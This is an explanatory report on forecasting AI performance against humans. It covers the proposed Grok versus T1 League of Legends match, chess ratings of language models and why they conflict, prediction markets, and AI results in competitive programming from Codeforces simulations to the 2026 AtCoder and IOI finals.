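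According to GameRevolution, Musk set two conditions. Grok would have to watch the monitor through a camera, seeing no more than a person with normal eyesight could, and its reactions and clicks could be no faster than a human's. The second condition left open the same dispute that arose over AlphaStar, because it didn't say whether the limit applied to average speed or to short bursts, and it didn't cover precision. The two conditions also didn't specify how many games would be played or which of the game's characters Grok had to be able to play.

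T1, the South Korean team that had just won the 2025 world championship, accepted, replying "We are ready, are you?" Riot's co-founder Marc Merrill offered to discuss the idea. Sheep Esports reported that the retired professional Yiliang "Doublelift" Peng promised to shave his head if he lost to Grok. T1's captain, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, predicted that his team would win, citing human instinct and teamwork (Outlook Respawn's *Faker Confident That T1 Can Beat Musk’s Grok 5 AI* (2025)).

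A prediction market on whether Grok would beat T1 during 2026 showed no recent trades in late April, according to Orrery's *Will Grok AI beat T1 in 2026?*. Even with more trading, the price alone would reveal little about how well people expected Grok to play, because it combines the chance of a match with Grok's chance of winning it. A price of 10%, for example, could mean a 20% chance of a match and a 50% chance that Grok would win it, or a certain match and a 10% chance that Grok would win.

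When Musk made the proposal, xAI expected to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025). The model was delayed, and in August the company released Grok 4.6 as its flagship instead (SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026)). On 10 November Musk said that Grok 4.8 had only just entered reinforcement learning, a late stage of training. He blamed the delay partly on a rewrite of the company's software, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* reports.

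That same day Musk suggested that Grok 5 might need another two or three months, which would put its release in January or February 2027, after the deadline he had set. It was still unreleased on 7 December, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. By early December there was no public sign of a match date, a result or a formal cancellation.

Forecasters who doubted that Grok would win in 2026 will almost certainly be right, but the delay doesn't show whether they judged its playing strength correctly. A rating forecast would have required successive Grok models to play on the game's ranked ladder under Musk's camera and click limits. The challenge came with no such ratings, so forecasters had no trend to extend.

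T1 lost 3–1 to the Chinese team BLG in the semifinals of the 2026 world championship (Gaete, 2026, *Se cortó la racha de Faker*). BLG's opponent in the final was the South Korean team Gen.G, and neither finalist had won the title before (정, 2026, *젠지와 BLG, 15일 오전 4시 월즈 결승 격돌…이기는 팀이 창단 첫 우승*). If Grok 5 plays T1 in 2027 before the next championship, T1 will therefore no longer be the reigning champions.

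## Chess played by language models

General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, learn mainly from text and can converse, write and program. They also learn some chess from the games and books in their training data. Since 2023 people have been betting on when such a model will beat a grandmaster rated 2700 or higher without help from a chess engine or from code it has written. The question is still open in December 2026. Musk's League of Legends challenge had no ratings from which to project a trend. Language models have many chess ratings, but those for a single model can differ by more than a thousand points.

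### One model, several ratings

The most useful ratings for a trend come from an online list of more than a hundred models and settings, tied to the Lichess scale. Its chart, *LLM Chess Ratings Over Time*, plots each model's rating by release date and draws a line through the models that set a new record. The models play one another and four anchors: the engine Eubos (2357), the neural networks Maia-1900 (1816) and Maia-1100 (1628), which imitate human players, and a program that moves at random. The random program's rating is set at 400 because Lichess ratings go no lower.

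In November 2026 the top-rated language model on this list was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2243. It had played only 13 games, and its rating deviation of 105 gives a 95% range of 2038 to 2449. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996 after 61 games. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, from September 2023, was rated 1643, still the highest rating for a model that doesn't write out its reasoning before it moves.

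Other testers get very different numbers. *ChessBench* (2026) rates the best model of July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at only 1149. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had models play 32 games each against eight engine settings and tied the results to Lichess ratings.

| Model | Lichess-anchored list | *ChessBench* | Bhaskar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
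| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2178 | 1149 | 2201 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2018 | 1015 | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1889 | 1100 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 1148 | 1029 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 378 | 1119 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1587 | – | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 735 | – | 1822 |

The figures from the Lichess-anchored list are for each model's high reasoning setting, except for the two Flash models, which ran on medium.

A different zero point can't explain these gaps, because it would shift every model by the same amount. GPT-5.5 is 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on ChessBench and 1,800 points behind it on the Lichess-anchored list. Even the two sets of ratings that use Lichess's scale agree only on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They differ by 484 points for Sol and 1,087 for Luna, far too much to be due to chance.

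### Prompts, illegal moves and anchors

Some of the disagreement comes from how testers present the game. Willison (2024) describes experiments in which giving a model three examples of positions and valid replies greatly improved its play. Having the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one, so that it could reconstruct the board, also helped.

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues systematically varied the format. In their standard test, a model sees no game history and has to ask for the board or a list of legal moves before it plays. When they supplied this information automatically, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini against a random mover rose by more than 20 percentage points. Removing the list of legal moves made the models play worse.

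The amount of reasoning also affects a model's rating. On the Lichess-anchored list, Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 at high effort and 623 at medium. More effort doesn't always raise the rating, though. GPT-5.5 is rated 523 at low effort and 378 at high.

Models lose many games because of illegal moves, and different testers penalize these moves differently. Suppose a model makes 40 moves in a game, each with the same chance of being legal. The table shows how often it would forfeit under three rules.

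| Share of moves that are legal | First illegal move loses | Second loses | Third loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 18% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 97% | 70% | 34% | 12% |
| 93% | 95% | 78% | 54% |

On the Lichess-anchored list, a player loses the game on its second illegal move. About 99.5% of GPT-6 Astra's moves are legal, compared with 97.2% for GPT-5.5 and 92.9% for OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. This helps explain why GPT-5.5 and o1 have lower ratings than the random mover, which always plays legal moves.

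ChessBench publishes a coherence score, which multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games without any illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.81, the same as a model would score over 40-move games if 99.5% of its moves were legal. On the Lichess-anchored list, 99.5 to 99.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's moves are legal, so it seems to break the rules about equally often in both tests.

If every game with an illegal move counts as a loss, a model that would otherwise score 99% against a weak opponent may score only 81%, which cuts its lead over that opponent from about 800 rating points to 250. Against an equal opponent, the same rate of forfeits would lower its rating by only about 60 points. A model that plays fairly well can therefore get a very low rating if it is tested against weak opponents under this rule.

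The ratings also use different anchors. Kolasani and colleagues used five levels of the engine Komodo Dragon, which they rated at 250 to 750 on the chess.com scale. The best model they tested, o3 at low effort, was rated 758, while o3 is rated 1334 on the Lichess-anchored list. By September 2025, Saplin had reported in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player. The notes to the *LLM Chess* leaderboard include a warning against comparing its ratings with FIDE's.

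Results against Eubos, the highest anchor on the Lichess-anchored list, suggest that the list's top ratings are too high. Eubos, which the operator added to measure the strongest models, has won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other. If its opponents' ratings averaged 2000, they should have scored about seven points instead of half a point. Eubos may have mostly met weaker models or be underrated itself, but models may also do better against the Maia networks, which make human mistakes, than against an engine that searches ahead. The operator expects models to do worse against people than their ratings imply, since people are better at finding and exploiting their weaknesses.

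Bhaskar and colleagues have the opposite problem, because their weakest opponent is rated 1978. Luna's rating of 1822 corresponds to only about three points in 32 games under the Elo formula. More games would help, but a single game with Sol often cost them over $15.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) ran over 800 games with 13 models and found that none could beat Maia-1100, which it describes as human amateur level, and that some lost to random play. But by November 2026, 20 models or settings had passed Maia-1100 on the Lichess-anchored list, where it is the anchor rated 1628. The paper came out in July, but models had been improving so quickly that a test of older ones is weak evidence of how well the best played in November.

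### Ratings without a human scale

Some tests can't show how models compare with people. In Game Arena, a project of Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle, models play only one another. According to Chessdom, its first ranking used over 40 matches for each pair of models, which is plenty to rank them. Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking in February.

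Puzzle scores can be compared with human results, but puzzles are a poor substitute for games. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 positions, each with a single best move. When it appeared in December, the best model solved fewer than 40%. Epoch also gave five people 20 puzzles each. Of these, players rated 2400 and 2035 both solved 75%, one rated 2265 solved 50%, and one rated 1700 solved 47%. With so few puzzles, a score of 75% has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the results only roughly indicate what rating a model's score corresponds to.

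Converting puzzle results to Elo can be very misleading. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an "Adjusted Elo" of 1790 for solving half of 1,000 puzzles. A version of GPT-4o released later that year is rated −53 on the Lichess-anchored list, based on 211 games. Finding one good move is much easier than playing a whole game without losing track of the pieces.

### Three lines to 2700

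To extend the trend on the Lichess-anchored list, we need to know what rating a 2700 FIDE grandmaster would have on it. The list estimates FIDE ratings from a survey of players, but the survey covers only Lichess ratings from 1715 to 2500. The list converts Carbon's Lichess rating of 2243 to about 2132 FIDE and Eubos's 2357 to about 2265, so one Lichess point equals about 1.17 FIDE points in this range. At that rate, the survey's upper limit of 2500 corresponds to about 2430 FIDE, which is 270 points below the 2700 threshold.

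If the same rate continued beyond the survey, 2700 FIDE would correspond to 2730 on Lichess. But Bhaskar and colleagues give 2730 as the Lichess blitz rating of the median grandmaster, and most grandmasters are closer to 2500 FIDE than to 2700. This suggests a threshold about 200 points higher, near 2930.

A model could win a single game well before it reached either level. If it had a FIDE rating of 2400, or about 2470 on Lichess, its expected score against a 2700 grandmaster would be 15%. If a fifth of the games were draws, it would win about 5% of its games and have a 40% chance of winning at least one of ten games.

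The table extends straight lines from three starting points through Carbon's November 2026 rating. Since the grandmaster's rating is fixed at 2700, human improvement doesn't affect the dates.

| Start of the line | Points per year | Reaches 2470 | Reaches 2730 | Reaches 2930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All record-holders: GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, 1643 in September 2023 | 189 | January 2028 | June 2029 | mid-2030 |
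| Reasoning models: o1, 148 in December 2024 | 1,093 | early 2027 | April 2027 | mid-2027 |
| 2026 only: Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2178 in February 2026 | 87 | June 2029 | June 2032 | late 2034 |

The choice of starting point shifts the date when the rating trend is projected to cross the threshold by five to seven years. Uncertainty about the threshold shifts that date by a few months on the steepest trend line and by more than two years on the flattest.

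The trend line for reasoning models is almost certainly too steep. The first step, from o1 to o3 in April 2025, added 1,186 points in four months, and the share of legal moves rose from 92.9% to 99.2%. A model can make that gain only once. Starting with o3 instead of o1 cuts the slope to 574 points a year and delays the crossing of 2730 from April to September 2027. Progress also slowed after o3. A straight line fitted to all the record-holding reasoning models would put the best one at about 2640 in November 2026, about 400 points above Carbon.

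The line for 2026 rests on two noisy ratings. Carbon is 65 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both have a rating deviation of 105, so the standard error of the difference is almost 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the February model, has about a one in three chance of being the stronger of the two. The slope could easily be 280 points a year, or negative.

The longest trend line may be unreliable because it joins two very different kinds of model. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct may owe its strength to its training data. Willison notes that OpenAI included chess games in the data for GPT-4, using only players rated 1800 or higher. No model beat the 2023 record until Gemini 3 Pro reached 1963 in November 2025. A forecaster who had extended the line through the record-holders one month earlier would have found no progress in two years and could not have projected a date for beating top human players.

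The most defensible range for when language models' ratings will pass those of top human players is therefore late 2027 into the 2030s. No anchor on the list is rated above 2357, so tracking the trend up to that point will require stronger anchors.

### What people are betting

The main market on this question is *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess* on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. It closes at the end of 2028. The opponent must be a grandmaster with a classical rating of at least 2700, but the game can be fast or slow. The two sides must exchange moves in written notation. Reputable media must regard the model as a language model. It may run many copies of itself to examine different moves, but it can't use an engine, a database of games, or a chess program it has written.

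The price on Manifold implied a 67% chance in early 2025. In early 2026, before the release of Gemini 4 and GPT-6, copies of the Manifold page showed 43% and 48%. In December 2025, *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gave an 80% chance that a "general frontier language model" would do it by the same deadline.

The two forecasts may be closer than they look. Ren and Khoja don't list the market's detailed conditions, but its price, like that of the market on Grok and T1, also depends on whether a suitable game takes place. For example, if a model has an 80% chance of becoming strong enough in time, and then a 60% chance of getting a qualifying game and winning it, the price should be 48%.

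Traders have argued about whether such a game would happen. The market's creator pointed out that Magnus Carlsen had already played ChatGPT under the required conditions. Another trader replied that Carlsen had agreed because losing was inconceivable, and that a grandmaster who might lose would be less willing to play without seeing a board. A duplicate market on Manifold, which leaves the format open but requires the grandmaster to try to win, stood at 55% in 2025.

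A trader on the main market also extended the trend in Epoch's puzzle scores and expected models to solve nearly all the puzzles by late 2027. When he asked what playing strength that would imply, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 2200 to 2400 and Grok 4.1 answered 2400 to 2800. The trend therefore gives a date for solving the puzzles but almost no information about beating a grandmaster.

Manifold's *Which of these Language Models will beat me at chess?* is a more regular test of a lower milestone. Its creator, who has a FIDE rating of about 1900, plays one game as White against most major new models, and a model loses if it makes three illegal moves. His opponents have included several versions of Claude and GPT-5, and no model released by spring 2026 had beaten him. Claude Opus 4.7 played well until it blundered a bishop. Meta's Muse Spark was the first to lose through illegal moves, after it persisted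 with a capture that he had said was impossible.

In 2025 he used the prices in this market to estimate future ratings. For example, if traders give models a 69% chance of beating a player rated 1900, the Elo formula gives the models a rating of 2039. The next table compares his estimates with ones calculated the same way from spring 2026 prices.

| Models announced before | Price in 2025 | His rating bound | Price in spring 2026 | Rating bound |
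|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 1900 | 21% | 1670 |
| 2028 | 69% | 2039 | 46% | 1872 |
| 2029 | 85% | 2202 | 78% | 2120 |
| 2030 | 91% | 2302 | 79% | 2130 |

He calls these upper bounds because he plays several models a year and a win by any one of them is enough. For example, if there were no draws, ten models with a true rating of 1600 would have about an 80% chance of at least one win against him, which his method would convert to a rating of almost 2150. The bounds aren't strict, though, because a draw counts as a failure in these bets, while the Elo formula counts it as half a point.

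Traders became more pessimistic about every year in the table, and their figures are well below those of the Lichess-anchored list. In spring 2026 they gave Gemini 4 a 27% chance of beating him. If Carbon's estimated FIDE rating of 2132 is right, its expected score against a 1900 player is 79%. One game isn't enough to show which figure is closer, but a series of ten would give much better evidence.

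### Queen and the meaning of "language model"

Bhaskar and colleagues also built their own chess model, Queen, which reached a rating of 2697 in their tests. This rating can't be compared directly with the 2700 milestone, mainly because part of Queen is a chess engine. The rating is also on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster has 2730, and its standard error is about 80 points because it is based on 32 games.

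The researchers built Queen by connecting SmolLM3, a small general language model, to a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero. The network processes the position and passes its internal signals to the language model, which writes an analysis and chooses a move. Neither part searches through moves as an ordinary engine does. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that the Leela network is rated 2987 on its own, so putting its judgement into words lowers Queen's rating by about 290 points.

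The researchers first trained the added connections on automatically generated questions about chess positions, such as which moves a piece can make or where the pieces stand after several moves. They then trained the model on explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Its rating was then 1782. In each later round, the model analysed the positions after three promising moves, and another language model merged the analyses into an explanation of the original position. The researchers used Stockfish to correct or discard bad moves, then trained the model on the remaining explanations. Seven of these rounds raised the model's rating by 915 points.

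The researchers removed the Leela network from an early version of Queen, rated 1782, and gave it the board as text instead. This text-only version lost all 32 games and was rated 514. Novaknown's headline that Queen falls to 514 without the engine refers to this early version, not the finished model. Two other weak systems in the tests were also rated exactly 514, which suggests that the number marks a score of zero. A player rated 1800 would lose all 32 games about 5% of the time, so the games alone show only that the text-only version is probably below 1800. Removing the network had a clearer effect on puzzles, where the share of first moves that were not mistakes fell from 73.9% to 9.7%.

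Queen does more than copy Leela's choices. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, it picked a different move from Leela 54% of the time. Whether its moves count as its own for a forecast depends on how the forecast is worded.

The 1900-rated player excludes chess-specific models and requires the ability to write code, so he would not count Queen. The duplicate market bars any engine that isn't a language model, so it seems to exclude Queen too. The main market is less clear, because it bans only help from outside the model's weights, and Leela's network is inside Queen's. But the market's creator wants to test whether a general intelligence can play chess without having been built for it.

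A looser definition could bring the date forward by years. Manifold's *Will end-to-end neural networks such as LLMs can beat the best human* requires only a neural network with a classical rating above 2700 that doesn't use explicit tree search. In 2024, a transformer trained only on chess reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 without search. Under this definition, the main remaining obstacle is the conversion to classical ratings.

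The wording also matters if a large laboratory trains a general model for chess. Queen's 915 points equal almost five years of progress at the list's long-run rate of 189 points a year. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small general model until it came close to much larger reasoning models, which showed that a model can improve without a built-in engine. If a laboratory did the same with its best model, the model's rating could rise far above all three trend lines. Traders would then have to decide whether the model still counts as one that wasn't created to play chess.

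## Programming contest ratings

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs that must pass hidden tests within time and memory limits. Language models have already overtaken the best humans in this field, though not yet in chess. In early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that one of the company's models might become the world's top competitive programmer by the end of that year. Whether he was right depends on which rating or contest is used to determine who is first.

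### How Codeforces rates contestants

Codeforces, a website that holds contests several times a week, gives its users Elo-style ratings. A round has hundreds or thousands of participants, so the site treats the final standings as a large set of one-against-one results. Its founder, who posts as MikeMirzayanov (2015), published the method in *Open Codeforces Rating System*. The Elo formula gives the chance that one contestant finishes higher than another, and adding up these chances gives each contestant an expected place:

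expected place = 1 + the sum, over all other contestants, of their chances of finishing higher.

Before one round in 2015, the user tourist had a rating of 3503 and an expected place of about 1.7. Petr, rated 3029, had an expected place of about 10.7.

After the round, the site takes the geometric mean of each contestant's expected and actual places. It then finds the rating at which a contestant would be expected to finish in that place, and moves the contestant's rating halfway there. For example, a contestant who was expected to finish 16th and came 4th gets a mean of √(16 × 4) = 8. If 8th is the expected place for someone rated 140 points higher, the contestant gains 70 points. The site then applies a small correction to limit rating inflation.

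One round is weak evidence of who is best. The Codeforces user turmax won a round in March 2026, which raised his rating by 188 points to 3559. Four weeks later he came 104th and lost 219 points.

### How laboratories simulate a rating

Codeforces banned AI tools from its contests on 14 September 2024, so laboratories estimate a model's rating by giving it the problems from past rounds. OpenAI describes its procedure in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that Codeforces cannot check whether contestants comply with the ban.

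The company used 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024, all later than the models' training data. A model could submit ten programs per problem, and the problem counted as solved if any of them passed all the tests. People can also resubmit, but during a contest they see only the results of preliminary tests.

In programming contests, faster solutions earn more points, and a model can work on every problem at once. To reduce this advantage, OpenAI gave its o3 model, for each problem it solved, the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts. The researchers then placed the model's total score for each contest in the real standings and chose the rating that made its ranks in the 12 contests most likely. They say that using o3's actual thinking time, with enough hardware, would have produced a higher rating.

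o3 could make only ten submissions per problem, but it wrote 1,162 candidate programs for each and used a learned scoring function to choose which to submit. On one problem with a difficulty rating of 2300, only six candidates were correct. Ten random picks would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, but o3 solved the problem without a failed submission.

Other researchers use different rules. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) allowed eight attempts and subtracted the expected penalties for wrong ones. In *Solvita* (2026), three models scored between 2700 and 2850 on their own and at least 3000 inside an agent system that repeatedly revised their work. Its test rounds date from mid-2024, so some of the solutions may have been in the models' training data, although the paper calls the rounds post-cutoff. As with language models playing chess, the rating describes the whole system, including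 how many attempts it makes and how it chooses among them.

### OpenAI's ratings from GPT-4o to o3

The table gives OpenAI's simulated ratings, which it published together in February 2025. OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students.

| System | Date | Rating | Human percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | released May 2024 | 808 | 11th |
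| o1-preview | released September 2024 | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | released December 2024 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | entered the IOI in September 2024 | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that failed the public tests | same | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection method | same | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | announced December 2024 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Better selection alone raised o1-ioi by 407 points, about ten years of progress at the historical rate in chess.

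A forecaster could have drawn widely different dates from these ratings. The top human rating on Codeforces in 2026 was about 3800. A straight line from GPT-4o to o3 rises 274 points a month and reaches that level in April 2025. But GPT-4o didn't reason at length before answering, and the switch to models that did could happen only once. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a rating of about 1300 for DeepMind's AlphaCode in early 2022. A line from AlphaCode to o3 rises 42 points a month and reaches 3800 in early 2027.

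Percentiles depend on the comparison group, as they did for AlphaStar. DeepMind (2022) estimated that AlphaCode ranked ahead of about 46% of contest participants (the top 54%), while o1-preview, with a slightly lower rating, ranked ahead of 62% of users.

### What Altman said

The Rundown AI's *DeepMind's AI math genius* reports that Altman made his forecast at the University of Tokyo. He said OpenAI's first reasoning model was around the millionth-best competitive programmer in the world, a later one reached the top 10,000, and o3 was 175th. He added that the company's internal benchmark was now "around 50" and that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year."

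Most of these ranks agree with the published ratings. If 175th place is the 99.8th percentile, the leaderboard has between 70,000 and 117,000 active users. The 89th percentile, where OpenAI put o1, is then between 7,700th and 12,900th place, which fits "top 10,000". The millionth place doesn't fit, because the leaderboard has far fewer than a million users, and even GPT-4o would have ranked better than 105,000th.

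Going from o3's 175th place to first meant gaining about 1,080 rating points, slightly more than the 1,051 between o1 and o3, though this last step looks small when measured in ranks.

### Three contests in 2025

An OpenAI model came second in the heuristic final of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2025, after working for ten hours without help, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. AtCoder is a Japanese contest site that invites the year's best performers to Tokyo for the finals. A heuristic contest sets one open-ended problem that is too hard to solve exactly. Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee known as Psyho, narrowly won. PC Gamer's *Humanity has prevailed (for now!) says former OpenAI employee* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying afterwards that models like o3 ranked "among the top 100" in coding and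 mathematics contests.

In August an OpenAI system scored higher than all but five of the 330 contestants at the IOI. The World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which teams of three students share a computer, followed in September. The winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 of the 12 problems, and the University of Tokyo solved ten (ICPC, 2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, OpenAI's system solved all 12 within the same five-hour limit. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, enough for second place among the university teams.

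If winning one leading contest makes a system number one, Altman's forecast came true more than three months early. But the ranks he listed, such as 175th for o3, were places on the Codeforces leaderboard, which compares individuals, including many who are no longer eligible for a student contest.

Little evidence shows where OpenAI stood on that scale at the end of 2025. In February 2026, Google published a simulated Codeforces rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think. The Codeforces user dhuamanilu (2026) noted that the model achieved this without tools, and Li and colleagues put that rating in eighth place. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026) left OpenAI's GPT-5.2 out of the comparison because requests to the model kept timing out.

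A better clue comes from Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI. During the AtCoder algorithm final in July 2026, he said the company's system could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Solving only the two easiest problems would have given it 1,800 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human.

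### Live wins in 2026

GrandCode, a system that Li and colleagues built on the open model Qwen 3.5, entered three live Codeforces rounds in March 2026, against the site's rules. They report that it came first in all three. Two of the rounds were in Division 2, which is meant for lower-rated users. The third was open to everyone, and the official history lists a different winner, turmax. Codeforces removes accounts it suspects of using AI, which would explain the difference.

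Li and colleagues submitted GrandCode's solutions from separate accounts as soon as they were ready, then resubmitted all of them from one account once the human contestants had nearly finished. They reported open-round scores of 16,511 with the early submission times and 15,008 from the single account. The higher score leaves out some penalties for repeated attempts, which they consider small.

The AtCoder finals in July, whose rules allowed an AI to take part, gave much clearer results. OpenAI won the heuristic contest even though the organisers had chosen a problem that should suit people. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports Dębiak's guess that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match its score.

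The algorithm final, which requires exact solutions, had five problems and 12 human finalists. OpenAI hadn't entered it in 2025 because its models weren't good enough. This time its system solved all five, including two that no finalist solved. It scored 8,300 points, while the runner-up, tour1st, scored 4,300. Going by the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, tour1st solved three problems. Each wrong attempt added a five-minute penalty that only mattered for breaking ties between equal scores, so OpenAI's wrong attempts on the harder problems could not have made it lose.

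In August, a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI problems while the contest was under way (Ginsburg, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). The model had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the human contestants. The human champion, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*, 2026).

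| Meaning of "first" | Earliest AI result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More problems solved than any ICPC finals team | September 2025 | only student teams took part |
| First in an open Codeforces round | March 2026 | the official record lists a human winner |
| Ahead of AtCoder's invited algorithm finalists | July 2026 | 12 opponents and five problems |
| Ahead of every IOI contestant | August 2026 | secondary-school students |
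| Highest Codeforces rating | none established | eighth by simulation in February 2026 |

The AtCoder algorithm final is the best test of Altman's forecast because the system faced the strongest individuals on the kind of problem Codeforces sets. By that standard, his forecast was about half a year too early. It was much closer than the trend line from GPT-4o and slightly closer than the one from AlphaCode. Altman had inside information, though such information had misled Coles in computer chess.

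### Did live results match the simulations?

In the first live test of the simulations, OpenAI's o1-ioi scored 213 points at the IOI, which put it at the 49th percentile, compared with the 98th percentile among Codeforces users. Countries send their best students to the IOI, so the lower percentile does not necessarily mean the simulations were wrong. The score also depended heavily on the number of attempts. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, the system would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) found that attempts mattered for models from mid-2025 too, which reached medal scores on past contests but rarely solved a problem on the first try.

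Nemotron did at least as well live as on past problems. It scored 502 on the 2025 IOI problems, 64 points above the gold-medal threshold, and later beat the 2026 threshold by 174 points live. Ginsburg's team improved the system between the two tests, so the comparison is not exact.

Tests on older contests poorly predicted how fast OpenAI's system would solve problems in the live AtCoder final. Minaiev said the system usually solved everything in under an hour in those tests, but in the final it needed about three hours for the fourth problem and longer for the fifth. He called both much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen before.

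None of these systems has both a simulated Codeforces rating and a long run of official rounds, so the accuracy of the simulated ratings is untested. Human results are also becoming a less reliable baseline. If some contestants secretly use AI, a model's rank in a recent round partly reflects how it compares with other models.

### Why the top ranks went by so quickly

AI rose through the top ranks faster than chess programs did, but more slowly than it had reached those ranks. From o3 to Gemini 3 Deep Think, the best published rating rose 731 points in 14 months, or about 630 a year, compared with about 40 a year for chess programs. A straight line through those two ratings reaches 3800 in August 2026, within weeks of the AtCoder final. The close match is partly luck, because the ratings come from different laboratories and two points are too few to estimate the line's margin of error.

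Progress has been fast partly because a computer can check a program automatically. Laboratories can therefore train models by reinforcement learning on thousands of problems, rewarding solutions that pass the tests. Go programs similarly learned from the results of games they played against themselves. A small Nemotron model scored 130 points on the 2025 IOI before specialised training and 291 after it.

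Checking also helps during a contest. When the same small model could generate, test and revise many solutions, its score rose to 468, above the gold-medal threshold. GrandCode wrote its own difficult test cases to find errors before submitting. Of its solutions to 50 Codeforces problems, 42 passed the official tests. With better test cases, 48 passed, and all 50 passed once it could also learn from failed submissions.

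Such gains change rank greatly in contests with few problems. At AtCoder, solving five problems instead of two turned a loss to tour1st into nearly double his score.

By November 2026, general models could solve contest problems that almost no human contestants could. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026) tested models on a problem from a Division 1 round that only one of 519 contestants had solved. That contestant, rated 3659, got it right after almost 110 minutes, while also working on the other problems. GPT-6.2 Astra produced a solution in 12½ minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in 15½. Both solutions matched a slow but reliable program on every small case, though the testers did not submit them to Codeforces. Claude Opus 5.5, which had no access to tools, produced only a command to test its idea.

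OpenAI's method can't give a finite rating to a model that finishes first in every simulated round, just as a perfect score in chess gives no finite performance rating.

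## Evidence from many games and tests together

Chess programs took almost half a century to get from beginner level to the top, while OpenAI's Dota 2 program went from random play to beating the world champions in under ten months. A forecaster can't tell from either case what to expect of the next game. Forecasting requires evidence from many games, and also from technologies outside games, because so few games have a long record.

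### From beginner to champion

In 2020 AI Impacts estimated how long programs took to go from the level of a human beginner to the level of the best players. AI Impacts covered chess and Grace covered Go. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) give estimates for those two games.

| Game | Beginner level | Top level | Years |
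|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |

Both ends of these ranges are uncertain. Arthur Samuel showed his draughts program on television in 1956. According to one later account, it easily beat novices, but AI Impacts considers its strength unclear and relies partly on a story that IBM's share price rose fifteen points after shareholders saw it. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. For StarCraft, Korzekwa relied on private conversations with people who write programs for the original game. The end date is AlphaStar's win at the sequel over Grzegorz Komincz, who finished around 13th in that year's championship standings, a high professional level but not the top.

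The list also leaves out games in which programs still lose to people, which makes the crossing look faster than it usually is.

A crossing time is of little use for predicting the last step, which is what most forecasts are about. Chess programs took 49 years to go from a rating of about 800 to 2902, or 43 points a year, so at that pace the final 200 points would have taken under five years. The crossing times also reflect progress made mostly by hobbyists and small university groups, so the Dota 2 record is a better guide once a large laboratory starts training on a game. Outside games, AI Impacts (2020) found that image classifiers took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

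### How often trends jump

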